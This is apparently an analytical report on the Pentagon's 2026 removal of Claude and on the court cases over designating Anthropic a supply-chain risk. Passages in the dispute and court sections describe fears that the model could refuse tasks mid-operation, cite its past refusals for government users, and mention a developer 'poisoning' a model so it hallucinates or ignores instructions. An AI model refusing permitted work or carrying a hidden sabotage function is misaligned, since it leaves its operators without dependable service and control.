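Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes Claude's later spread through the department to an agreement to combine it with Palantir's technology, which was already approved for classified operations. Many commands already had Palantir's system, so Anthropic didn't have to persuade each of them to adopt a new one.

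OpenAI concentrated on unclassified government work until 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. But officials had approved Microsoft's Azure services, which include OpenAI's models, at the highest classification level months before OpenAI's June 2025 award, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

This casts doubt on a common claim about Claude. TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*, for instance, calls it the only model "authorized for use in classified operations". If that refers to security approval for the hosting, Microsoft's service seems to be a counterexample. The claim is more believable if it means that Claude was the only frontier model the military used in classified operations. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic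 by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that Michael similarly said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

Security rules alone don't explain this reliance, because the department had at least one approved way to use a rival's models in 2025 and apparently built little on it. It could have asked Palantir to make Maven work with two models from the beginning, but this would have required extra testing. Before the dispute, spending money on that would have seemed unnecessary.

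### The May 2026 agreements

After the break with Anthropic, the department quickly made deals with OpenAI and xAI for classified use, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI chose to sell to national security customers through Amazon, which already hosted much of the government's classified work. OpenAI's revised agreement with Microsoft allowed such sales through rival clouds.

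On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks that support mission planning, weapons targeting and other work. The companies were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a young developer of open models. Harris and Cho count eight companies by the same date.

Of the seven companies, perhaps three offered analysts a general-purpose model similar in quality to Claude: OpenAI, Google and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft mainly supply the clouds that run other companies' models, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. A choice of three models was still a great improvement on having only one.

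After the agreements were signed, those models still had to be hosted, approved and integrated before the military could use them. OpenAI's deal was about two months old when the department made its announcement, but the military was still using Claude. Until a second model could do the work, *C*, the department's loss from stopping the first one, was almost as high as if it had no second contract.

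### GenAI.mil and what it can't do

GenAI.mil is a separate system for unclassified work. At its launch in December 2025, officials planned to offer Claude, ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini, but the dispute ended the plans for Claude, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform therefore relied on Google alone for almost nine months, much as Maven had relied on Anthropic. A department official now says the aim is to prevent "AI vendor lock".

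The number of users rose quickly at first. The department reported more than 1.3 million in May 2026 and almost 1.7 million by the beginning of July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The latest count, from late September, is more than 2 million in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Mazol's lower total from a day earlier matches the July count, so he may have quoted an old figure. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could explain some of the growth since July.

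Some reports make the growth look even steeper. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives 80,000 as the number of users at launch, but Mazol gave it as the number who had used the department's earlier in-house tools.

The number of prompts says more about how much people rely on the platform. In its first five months, the department counted "tens of millions" of them. Even if the total was just under 100 million, the average was at most

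100 million ÷ 1.3 million ≈ 77 prompts per user,

or roughly one every two days. A few people probably sent thousands and most sent very few. Some of the use is also compulsory. One official told Vincent that he turns away staff who bring him work they haven't run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. His staff will appear in the usage figures whether or not the tool helps them.

The department said in May that the GenAI.mil platform had cut "many tasks from months to days", according to DW. But another official, who pays for Claude at home, said he could do in 20 minutes there what would take him four hours on government systems. He complained, "There's no API [programming interface] access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." He also couldn't connect the platform to his inbox.

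The official's complaint about agents seems to contradict the department, which had counted hundreds of thousands of them by May and sent trainers to Pearl Harbor in July to teach sailors to build more. The two may mean different things by the word. Many "agents" on GenAI.mil are probably saved instructions for a chatbot, like the custom assistants in the new ChatGPT version. The official appears to want software that can act in other programs, for example by reading and answering email.

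As with the OneGov chat products, these limits make switching easy, and stopping Gemini on the platform would interrupt fewer processes than removing a model from Maven. If the department does what the official wants, its staff will get more done but will also find it harder to stop using Gemini.

### Who needs whom

The Pentagon was never an important source of income for Anthropic. If the department had spent the full $200 million over two years, it would have paid $100 million a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $14 billion in February 2026, so the most that the contract could have added was

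$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%.

At that rate, Anthropic earned as much from its other customers in under three days. Counting only the $2 million in the records lowers the share to about 0.01%. Fortune (2026) called the cancellation "not a huge blow" to a company that expected at least $18 billion in revenue that year.

This calculation leaves out Anthropic's earnings through Palantir and Amazon. It also leaves out the value of having the Pentagon as a reference, since large companies often take secret government work as a sign that a supplier is trustworthy. But even several times 0.7% would be a small share, so Anthropic could afford to refuse the department's terms, while the department would have to rebuild working systems if it lost Claude. Anthropic held out for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than for a higher price as a supplier does in the usual hold-up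 problem. More money from the department would not have settled the dispute, because it was about who controls the model's use.

A government that relies heavily on a model and finds a dangerous fault in it should be able to demand a repair before considering a shutdown, but the imbalance weakens that demand. A customer that accounts for less than 1% of a provider's revenue can't get much by threatening to leave, especially if the provider knows that leaving would take months. The government has to rely on the provider's goodwill, the provider's concern for its reputation, or its own legal powers.

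Those powers are much stronger than the contract. A supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that allows an agency to exclude a supplier's products, can also force military contractors to drop the supplier from their government work. Fortune thought the main danger to Anthropic was how many other businesses might have to stop using Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. The company has an interest in a high estimate, but even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its contract. The government can also restrict exports, as it did for 18 days in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's newest models.

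Such measures don't always weaken a provider. Harris and Cho report that the dispute made contractors cautious but also brought a surge of public interest in Claude. In November 2026, while the Pentagon still excluded Anthropic, the company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, about 400 times the ceiling of the 2025 award. Investors evidently thought Anthropic could do without the department.

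The government can also harm itself by using its power over contractors. Because the military got Claude through Palantir, ordering contractors to stop using the model would also take it away from the department's own analysts.

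## The removal of Claude from the Pentagon in 2026

In late February and early March 2026, the Defense Department ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude in military work, just as it was starting a war in which its analysts relied on the model. The removal took a little over seven months. It is the clearest case so far of a government dropping a provider it depended on, although the department's reasons had little to do with the model being dangerous.

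### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon wanted every AI company that supplied it to accept a contract term allowing it to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would allow most military uses of Claude but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which fire without human involvement.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. According to Harris and Cho's summary, it considered today's frontier models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and thought that using them this way would endanger American soldiers and civilians. It regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. More reliable models could remove the first objection, and Anthropic offered to work with the department on developing them, but the second objection would remain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,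 also said that as far as he knew, the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of Claude.

The department replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal or against its rules, and it objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), officials argued that both exceptions have many grey areas and that they couldn't settle individual cases with a private company. The department held that once the military had bought a tool, the military's own standards and procedures should determine how to use it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said no company would "dictate the terms" of the department's operational decisions.

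Much of the dispute seems to have been over what counted as "mass surveillance". A single anonymous source told Axios that the department's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the analysis of Americans' location data, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. The government can legally buy much of this data, so a use could be lawful and still be one that Anthropic wanted to rule out.

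Officials also worried about their dependence on Claude. In January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the operation had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a sign that they might lose access. Michael, the department's technology chief, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the software might refuse a task in the middle of the next such operation. Michael recalled that the leadership had a "whoa moment" when it realised it was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). He told this story a week after the break with Anthropic, when he had good reason to make the decision look prudent, but it fits what he did next. He said he needed "redundancy", and he brought OpenAI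 and xAI onto classified networks and pursued Google.

He later went further, saying in November that Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This claimed ban is much broader than the two exceptions and difficult to reconcile with the military's use of Claude inside Maven, which helps to manage battles.

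The department's deal with OpenAI suggests that the wording of the limits was not the main problem. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic had asked for similar limits. The two companies may have differed over who would interpret the limits in a doubtful case, and personal hostility probably played a part too. Michael had publicly called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex".

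### The announcement and the written orders

Before the break, officials threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to give the military more authority over the company's products. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security while the second implied it was essential, and over the following months the department acted as if it were both.

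Amodei rejected the department's final offer on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Claude was "extensively deployed" in mission-critical work such as intelligence analysis. He promised that if the department decided to leave, Anthropic would keep its models available "for as long as required" and help the department move to another provider.

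Hegseth had set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. the next day, a Friday. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly after it, Hegseth announced the designation and gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, during which it had to keep supplying the government. *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* reports that Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not cooperate with the handover.

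Hegseth also declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The written order was much narrower. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the letter Anthropic received on 4 March covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion and said the company could keep offering Claude to all its customers except the department (The Straits Times, *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*). Legal limits are the most likely reason for the change. But the wider ban would also have affected Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts much of the government's classified work, so enforcing it could have disrupted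 far more than the department's access to Claude.

On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had 180 days, until 2 September if counted from the date of the memo, to stop using the products in their work for the department.

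Davies allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". Units had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only she could approve it. Her conditions are close to a definition of operational dependence, since they required important work that no other model could do.

The exemption would be a poor fit for a model that really was dangerous. Davies justified the removal by warning that adversaries could exploit weaknesses and create "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". Such an attack would do the most harm in mission-critical work, which she was prepared to exempt. Under the threshold formula, a unit with a very high *C* could keep the model even if its *H* was also very high.

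The department apparently didn't know how large *C* was when it gave the order, since it told contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic as part of the removal. If it had weighed the costs first, it would have asked them before the announcement. In October, 17 former national security officials made a similar complaint about the designation, telling the appeals court that the department had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

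### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the US military kept using Claude. A source familiar with this work told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted large numbers of intelligence reports, looked for patterns and summarised the findings faster than a human analyst could.

Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis, and that a human was still "in the loop". He was talking about AI in general, so his numbers don't measure Claude's contribution. But Claude was then the only frontier model in regular use on the classified networks, and analysts working at that speed would have felt its absence immediately.

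The Pentagon had no replacement ready. On 17 March, Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By then the State Department had replaced the model behind its chatbot over a weekend.

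The department's formal reason for excluding Anthropic makes this wartime use look odd. It feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, the department said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems. Michael also raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it hallucinated on purpose or ignored instructions.

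Officials may have exaggerated the risk of a refusal they considered unlikely, but keeping Claude for a while also made sense if they were sincere. If Claude refused a task in mid-operation, analysts would lose the use of the model, just as they would if it were switched off. The harm from a refusal, *H*, was therefore about as large as the harm from stopping immediately, *C*. If the two are equal, the condition *p* × *H* > *C* can't hold, whatever the probability of a refusal, *p*, because stopping at once makes a possible loss certain. A refusal is somewhat worse than a planned stop because nobody can choose when it happens, but this only changes the result if *p* is already high. It was therefore sensible to install a replacement before removing Claude.

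That reasoning doesn't apply to a sabotaged model, which could send analysts to the wrong targets and do much more harm than having no model. If officials had believed that Anthropic's staff were likely to sabotage Claude, it would have been reckless to keep using it for a thousand targets a day. Their conduct suggests that they worried mainly about losing access.

### What it cost to leave

Three weeks into the phase-out, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, most of whom were unhappy about it. According to the Reuters report in Military Times, some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers who had written software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were frustrated to lose it. Others stood to lose agents they had built to sift data.

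Maven needed more work because it contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code. One source said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Ordinary code keeps running without the AI that wrote it, so Palantir presumably did not have to rewrite everything. The difficult parts were those that sent requests to Claude while Maven was running.

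The replacements also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The department allowed about six months for the whole removal and finished in a little over seven, so either his estimate was too high for this case or officials shortened the process. Both are plausible, since Microsoft's service already had approval for classified work, and the department had staked its reputation on removing Claude and was unlikely to let certification run into 2027.

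Some staff deliberately delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. That hope had some basis, since Amodei said in early March that the two sides had been having productive conversations, though Michael then denied any active negotiation, according to KQ2. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

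The delays are an imperfect measure of dependence, because users who expect to reinstall Claude in the summer will resist removing it, as will those who can't work without it. Court rulings encouraged the expectation that Claude would return, because a judge blocked one version of the designation in March, although another court left a second version in force in April. Users might have delayed less under an order with a firmer legal basis, even if removing Claude had disrupted their work just as much.

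Many of Reuters' sources also liked Claude. One contractor called it "the best" and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Others in the defence industry were much calmer about the removal. Capital Brief quotes Harstrick, who spoke for a group of defence technology companies, as saying within days of the announcement that they were already replacing Claude. Observers expected Lockheed Martin to remove it too. These companies read the department's requirements strictly because they had large contracts to protect. Replacing Claude was probably also easier for them than for an intelligence unit, especially if their engineers used it mostly to write code on ordinary office networks.

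In September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael had forced Claude out, so he was unlikely to say that soldiers missed it. But he and the contractor who criticised Grok in March may both have been right, because the companies had released better models since then. The long phase-out gave competitors time to catch up, which made switching easier without any effort by the Pentagon.

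### Newer Anthropic models at the NSA

While most of the Defense Department was preparing to give up Claude, its National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was acquiring a more powerful Anthropic model. The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which cites two sources of Axios. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic had given it to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for a general release. TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban* adds that use of Mythos had spread more widely within the department.

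By June, half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it adapt Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. It was unclear whether the engineers helped with live attacks, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

The NSA had access to a still newer model, Mythos 5, until the June export restrictions interrupted that access. Some of its analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The Pentagon's own ban, then more than three months old, had apparently not ended the analysts' access to Mythos.

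It is unclear whether Davies granted the NSA an exemption. In May, Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, but he called Mythos a separate "national security moment" (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*). His reason was that the model could find and repair security flaws, which he said concerned the whole government.

The NSA wanted Mythos because the model could do something valuable that its existing tools could not. Switching costs can't explain its interest, since it had no Mythos workflows to rebuild. The model did not exist outside Anthropic's small programme until April, a month after the memo. A ban on a provider may be hardest to maintain when the provider releases something better than its competitors have. An exception like this does little harm when the dispute is over contract terms, but after a safety incident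 it could leave the provider's most capable model running in an agency that uses it to attack other countries' computers.

### Finishing a month late

The department missed its own limit, as the timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | State of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out |
| 6 March | 7 | Davies sets a limit of 180 days |
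| 17 March | 18 | Stanley says the move is still more than a month from starting |
| 1 May | 63 | The department has agreements with several other suppliers for classified networks |
| 2 September | 187 | The 180-day limit runs out |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
| Early October | About 220 | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

On 3 September, the day after the limit ran out, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban because of comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. A week later Michael promised to finish the removal by the end of the month. He didn't say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, so the remaining tenth could have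 been a few forgotten tools or some of the most important ones.

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to a spokesperson who spoke to MeriTalk shortly after an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September. Some people who had been waiting for Anthropic to win may have given up after the ruling, but the department did not explain why it had missed its deadline.

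TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering the week before it announced the end of its use. The BBC's sources also said that the model was still supporting operations against Iran. One said that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

This seems to contradict Michael's statement that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", because the BBC's sources also described Claude as part of Maven. But in TVN24's account, those sources did not say when Claude left the system. They also said that Maven sent data to other language models as well as Claude, as one would expect during a gradual replacement. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, thought that Claude's deep integration with Maven had made it hard to remove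 quickly. Her view is compatible with a removal in early summer.

Michael may well have been right about Maven while intelligence staff kept using Claude elsewhere, since the main job CBS's source described, summarising intelligence reports, doesn't require a targeting platform. Or he may have used "transitioned" to mean only that Maven's users had another model available, and some may have kept choosing Claude. The public evidence doesn't settle this, but either way the department was using Claude in a war seven months after calling it an unacceptable risk.

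The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude entirely. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether it was still using Claude, he said "not for sort of war activities", and not for supply-chain work or the things that Anthropic refused to do. His statement is much narrower than the spokesperson's and does not rule out the NSA still using Mythos to look for security flaws.

### Why dependence delayed the removal but not the order

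Under the simple version of the hesitation argument, a government in the Pentagon's position would have backed down. The Pentagon was about to start a war, relied on one model for classified work and had no replacement ready, but it gave the order anyway. A more cautious government would have signed the May agreements before breaking with Anthropic.

Michael's story about the Venezuela raid suggests that dependence made the break more likely. A government that discovers how much it needs a supplier may hesitate to offend it, or may decide that it can't tolerate needing a company that sets conditions and accept a painful separation now to avoid a worse one later. The second reaction is more likely when other suppliers are willing to step in, as OpenAI and xAI were. The department responded to its fear of depending on Anthropic by buying similar models from more companies, not by using less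 AI. Having more suppliers would not help in a general halt.

As the hesitation argument predicted, dependence affected how the department carried out the order. The department allowed a long phase-out, exempted work that had no alternative and continued to use Claude in Iran. It could not take Claude away from its analysts until it had a replacement. Most civilian agencies under the same presidential order needed only days, probably more because they had replacements ready than because of their view of Anthropic.

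It is much harder to infer from this what the government would do about a dangerous model. The dispute was about who controls the military's use of Claude, and officials wanted things from it that a safety order would not provide. They wanted to show other companies that the government sets the terms, and a federal judge later found that they had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic. If *B* is the value that officials placed on this, they would act when

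*p* × *H* + *B* > *C*.

If *B* is large enough, a government will order a removal even if it thinks the model is perfectly safe. The decision of 27 February therefore doesn't show how much risk the department would have to see before it stopped using a model it relied on. If engineers warned about a provider that officials were on good terms with, *B* might be zero or even negative, since the order would embarrass a partner.

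Anthropic also made the slow removal possible by continuing to supply the department after it had publicly denounced the company. The extra months of service helped the department as long as Claude worked normally. If the model itself had been faulty, keeping it longer would have added to the danger. By Stanley's estimate of 17 March, the department would then have had to fight for more than a month with either a faulty model or none.

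## The court cases over excluding Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026 because the Defense Department had excluded it under two laws. It won in California and lost in Washington. The department needed only one of the laws, so it could keep excluding the company. In the Washington case, the judges held that a company's own safety limits can make it a supply-chain risk, even if it has good reasons for them.

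### Two laws with similar wording

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that hostile code could reach military systems through the global technology industry. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains its requirements in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law covers only the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. To exclude a supplier, the Secretary of Defense must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

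The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It requires similar written findings, but the risk can come from "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | § 3252 | § 4713 (FASCSA) |
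|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the government may exclude | The supplier's products in national security systems, including through contractors | The supplier's information technology in the agency's contracts and subcontracts |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay in an emergency |
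| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September |

Lin thought that Congress had left the usual contractor protections out of § 3252 because most adversaries are foreign and have no constitutional right to a hearing. FASCSA, by contrast, covers "any person", which includes ordinary American companies, and this is probably why it normally gives them a chance to respond.

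Both laws let the government ban its own use of a product and its contractors' use, but neither lets it order a withdrawal or a general halt. Anthropic could still sell Claude to every private customer. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the FASCSA ban covers only work on the government contract, so even a military contractor may use Claude for other clients or in its own back office. Hegseth had announced a much wider ban on business with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute supported it.

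### The injunction and the refused stay

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. She said the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to CGTN (2026). But she left the department free to stop using Claude and move to other providers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, probably because the FASCSA exclusion was outside her jurisdiction and was enough to continue the removal.

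Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that exclusion while the case continued. On 8 April the judges refused, without deciding whether the exclusion was lawful. MeriTalk quotes them as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

This was a good reason not to tell the department which model to use. However, a suspension wouldn't have taken any technology away from the military, whose analysts were using Claude in the war with Iran at the time. It would mainly have spared contractors from having to remove Claude.

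### The California judgment

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation.

The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that a model on a classified network is a fixed copy, and that Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Cloud companies and the department test each new version before they install it. The government then dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version in ways that tests would miss. Lin observed that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the government had conceded that Claude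 was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The department's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company, largely because of the company's public statements. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for those statements violated the First Amendment, and that the government had denied it due process by not warning it first. She also held that openly insisting on contract terms is not the covert sabotage that § 3252 covers. The department had also broken its own rules, which assign the risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

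Anthropic did not persuade Lin that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority by ordering agencies to stop using its products. She also emphasised that the department may choose its own suppliers. Under the judgment, a government that considers a model dangerous can therefore still stop using it through ordinary purchasing decisions, without first proving sabotage.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision and the dissent

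A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under FASCSA. The case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the phrase must refer to hostile acts because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority answered that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and doesn't always imply a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but called the manipulation a "certainty".

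The majority relied on Claude's refusal of tasks for government users "on more than one occasion" and on a disagreement between Anthropic and the department about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals that the government kept citing in her court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

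The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. The department had not given the advance notice that FASCSA normally requires, but the majority considered this harmless because a response from Anthropic would not have changed the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Law & Crime's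 *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*).

The two courts' readings of the law are compatible because they concern different statutes, but the courts disagree about why the department acted. Lin found that it was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. In the California case, the government also said it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, which makes the refusal to sign a less convincing explanation for the department's action.

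On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

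The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour, but three cases is a small sample.

Steptoe noted that, as of 19 October, the department had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. Contractors have no duty to remove Claude unless a contracting officer specifically directs them to in writing.

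### The argument about lives

The government's best argument is that soldiers could die if a model refuses to work during an operation. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". If a model mistook an air-defence crew's request for a forbidden one, the crew might have only seconds to find another way to respond. Tests before deployment reduce this danger, but they can't reproduce every situation that will arise in a war.

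Michael also said in a sworn declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the department call the company "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for a supplier's permission. A military can reasonably reject such an arrangement even if it would rarely matter, and judges are badly placed to decide how much of this risk soldiers should bear.

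That is a strong case for not using Claude in weapons or air defence. Anthropic's lawyer accepted that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But declining to buy Claude directly would not keep it out of software that the department buys from contractors. Lin suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with this, and cited one that restricts subcontracts with excluded companies. That rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may include much of the software that contains Claude. The government therefore had a plausible reason for a contractor ban, although Michael's memo did not mention this reason.

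The majority's interpretation goes much further than this argument requires. Other leading AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If training a model to refuse is "manipulation", ChatGPT and Gemini also meet that part of the definition. A supplier's main remaining protection is that the agency must find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable. The court accepted both findings about Anthropic, even though Lin found no discussion of any milder measure in the government's record.

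### Can a supplier be both a risk and indispensable?

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened both to impose the designation and to use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its two limits. Amodei later called the two threats contradictory, and Lin found them inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth carried out only the designation, so the courts never had to decide whether the Act allows such compulsion.

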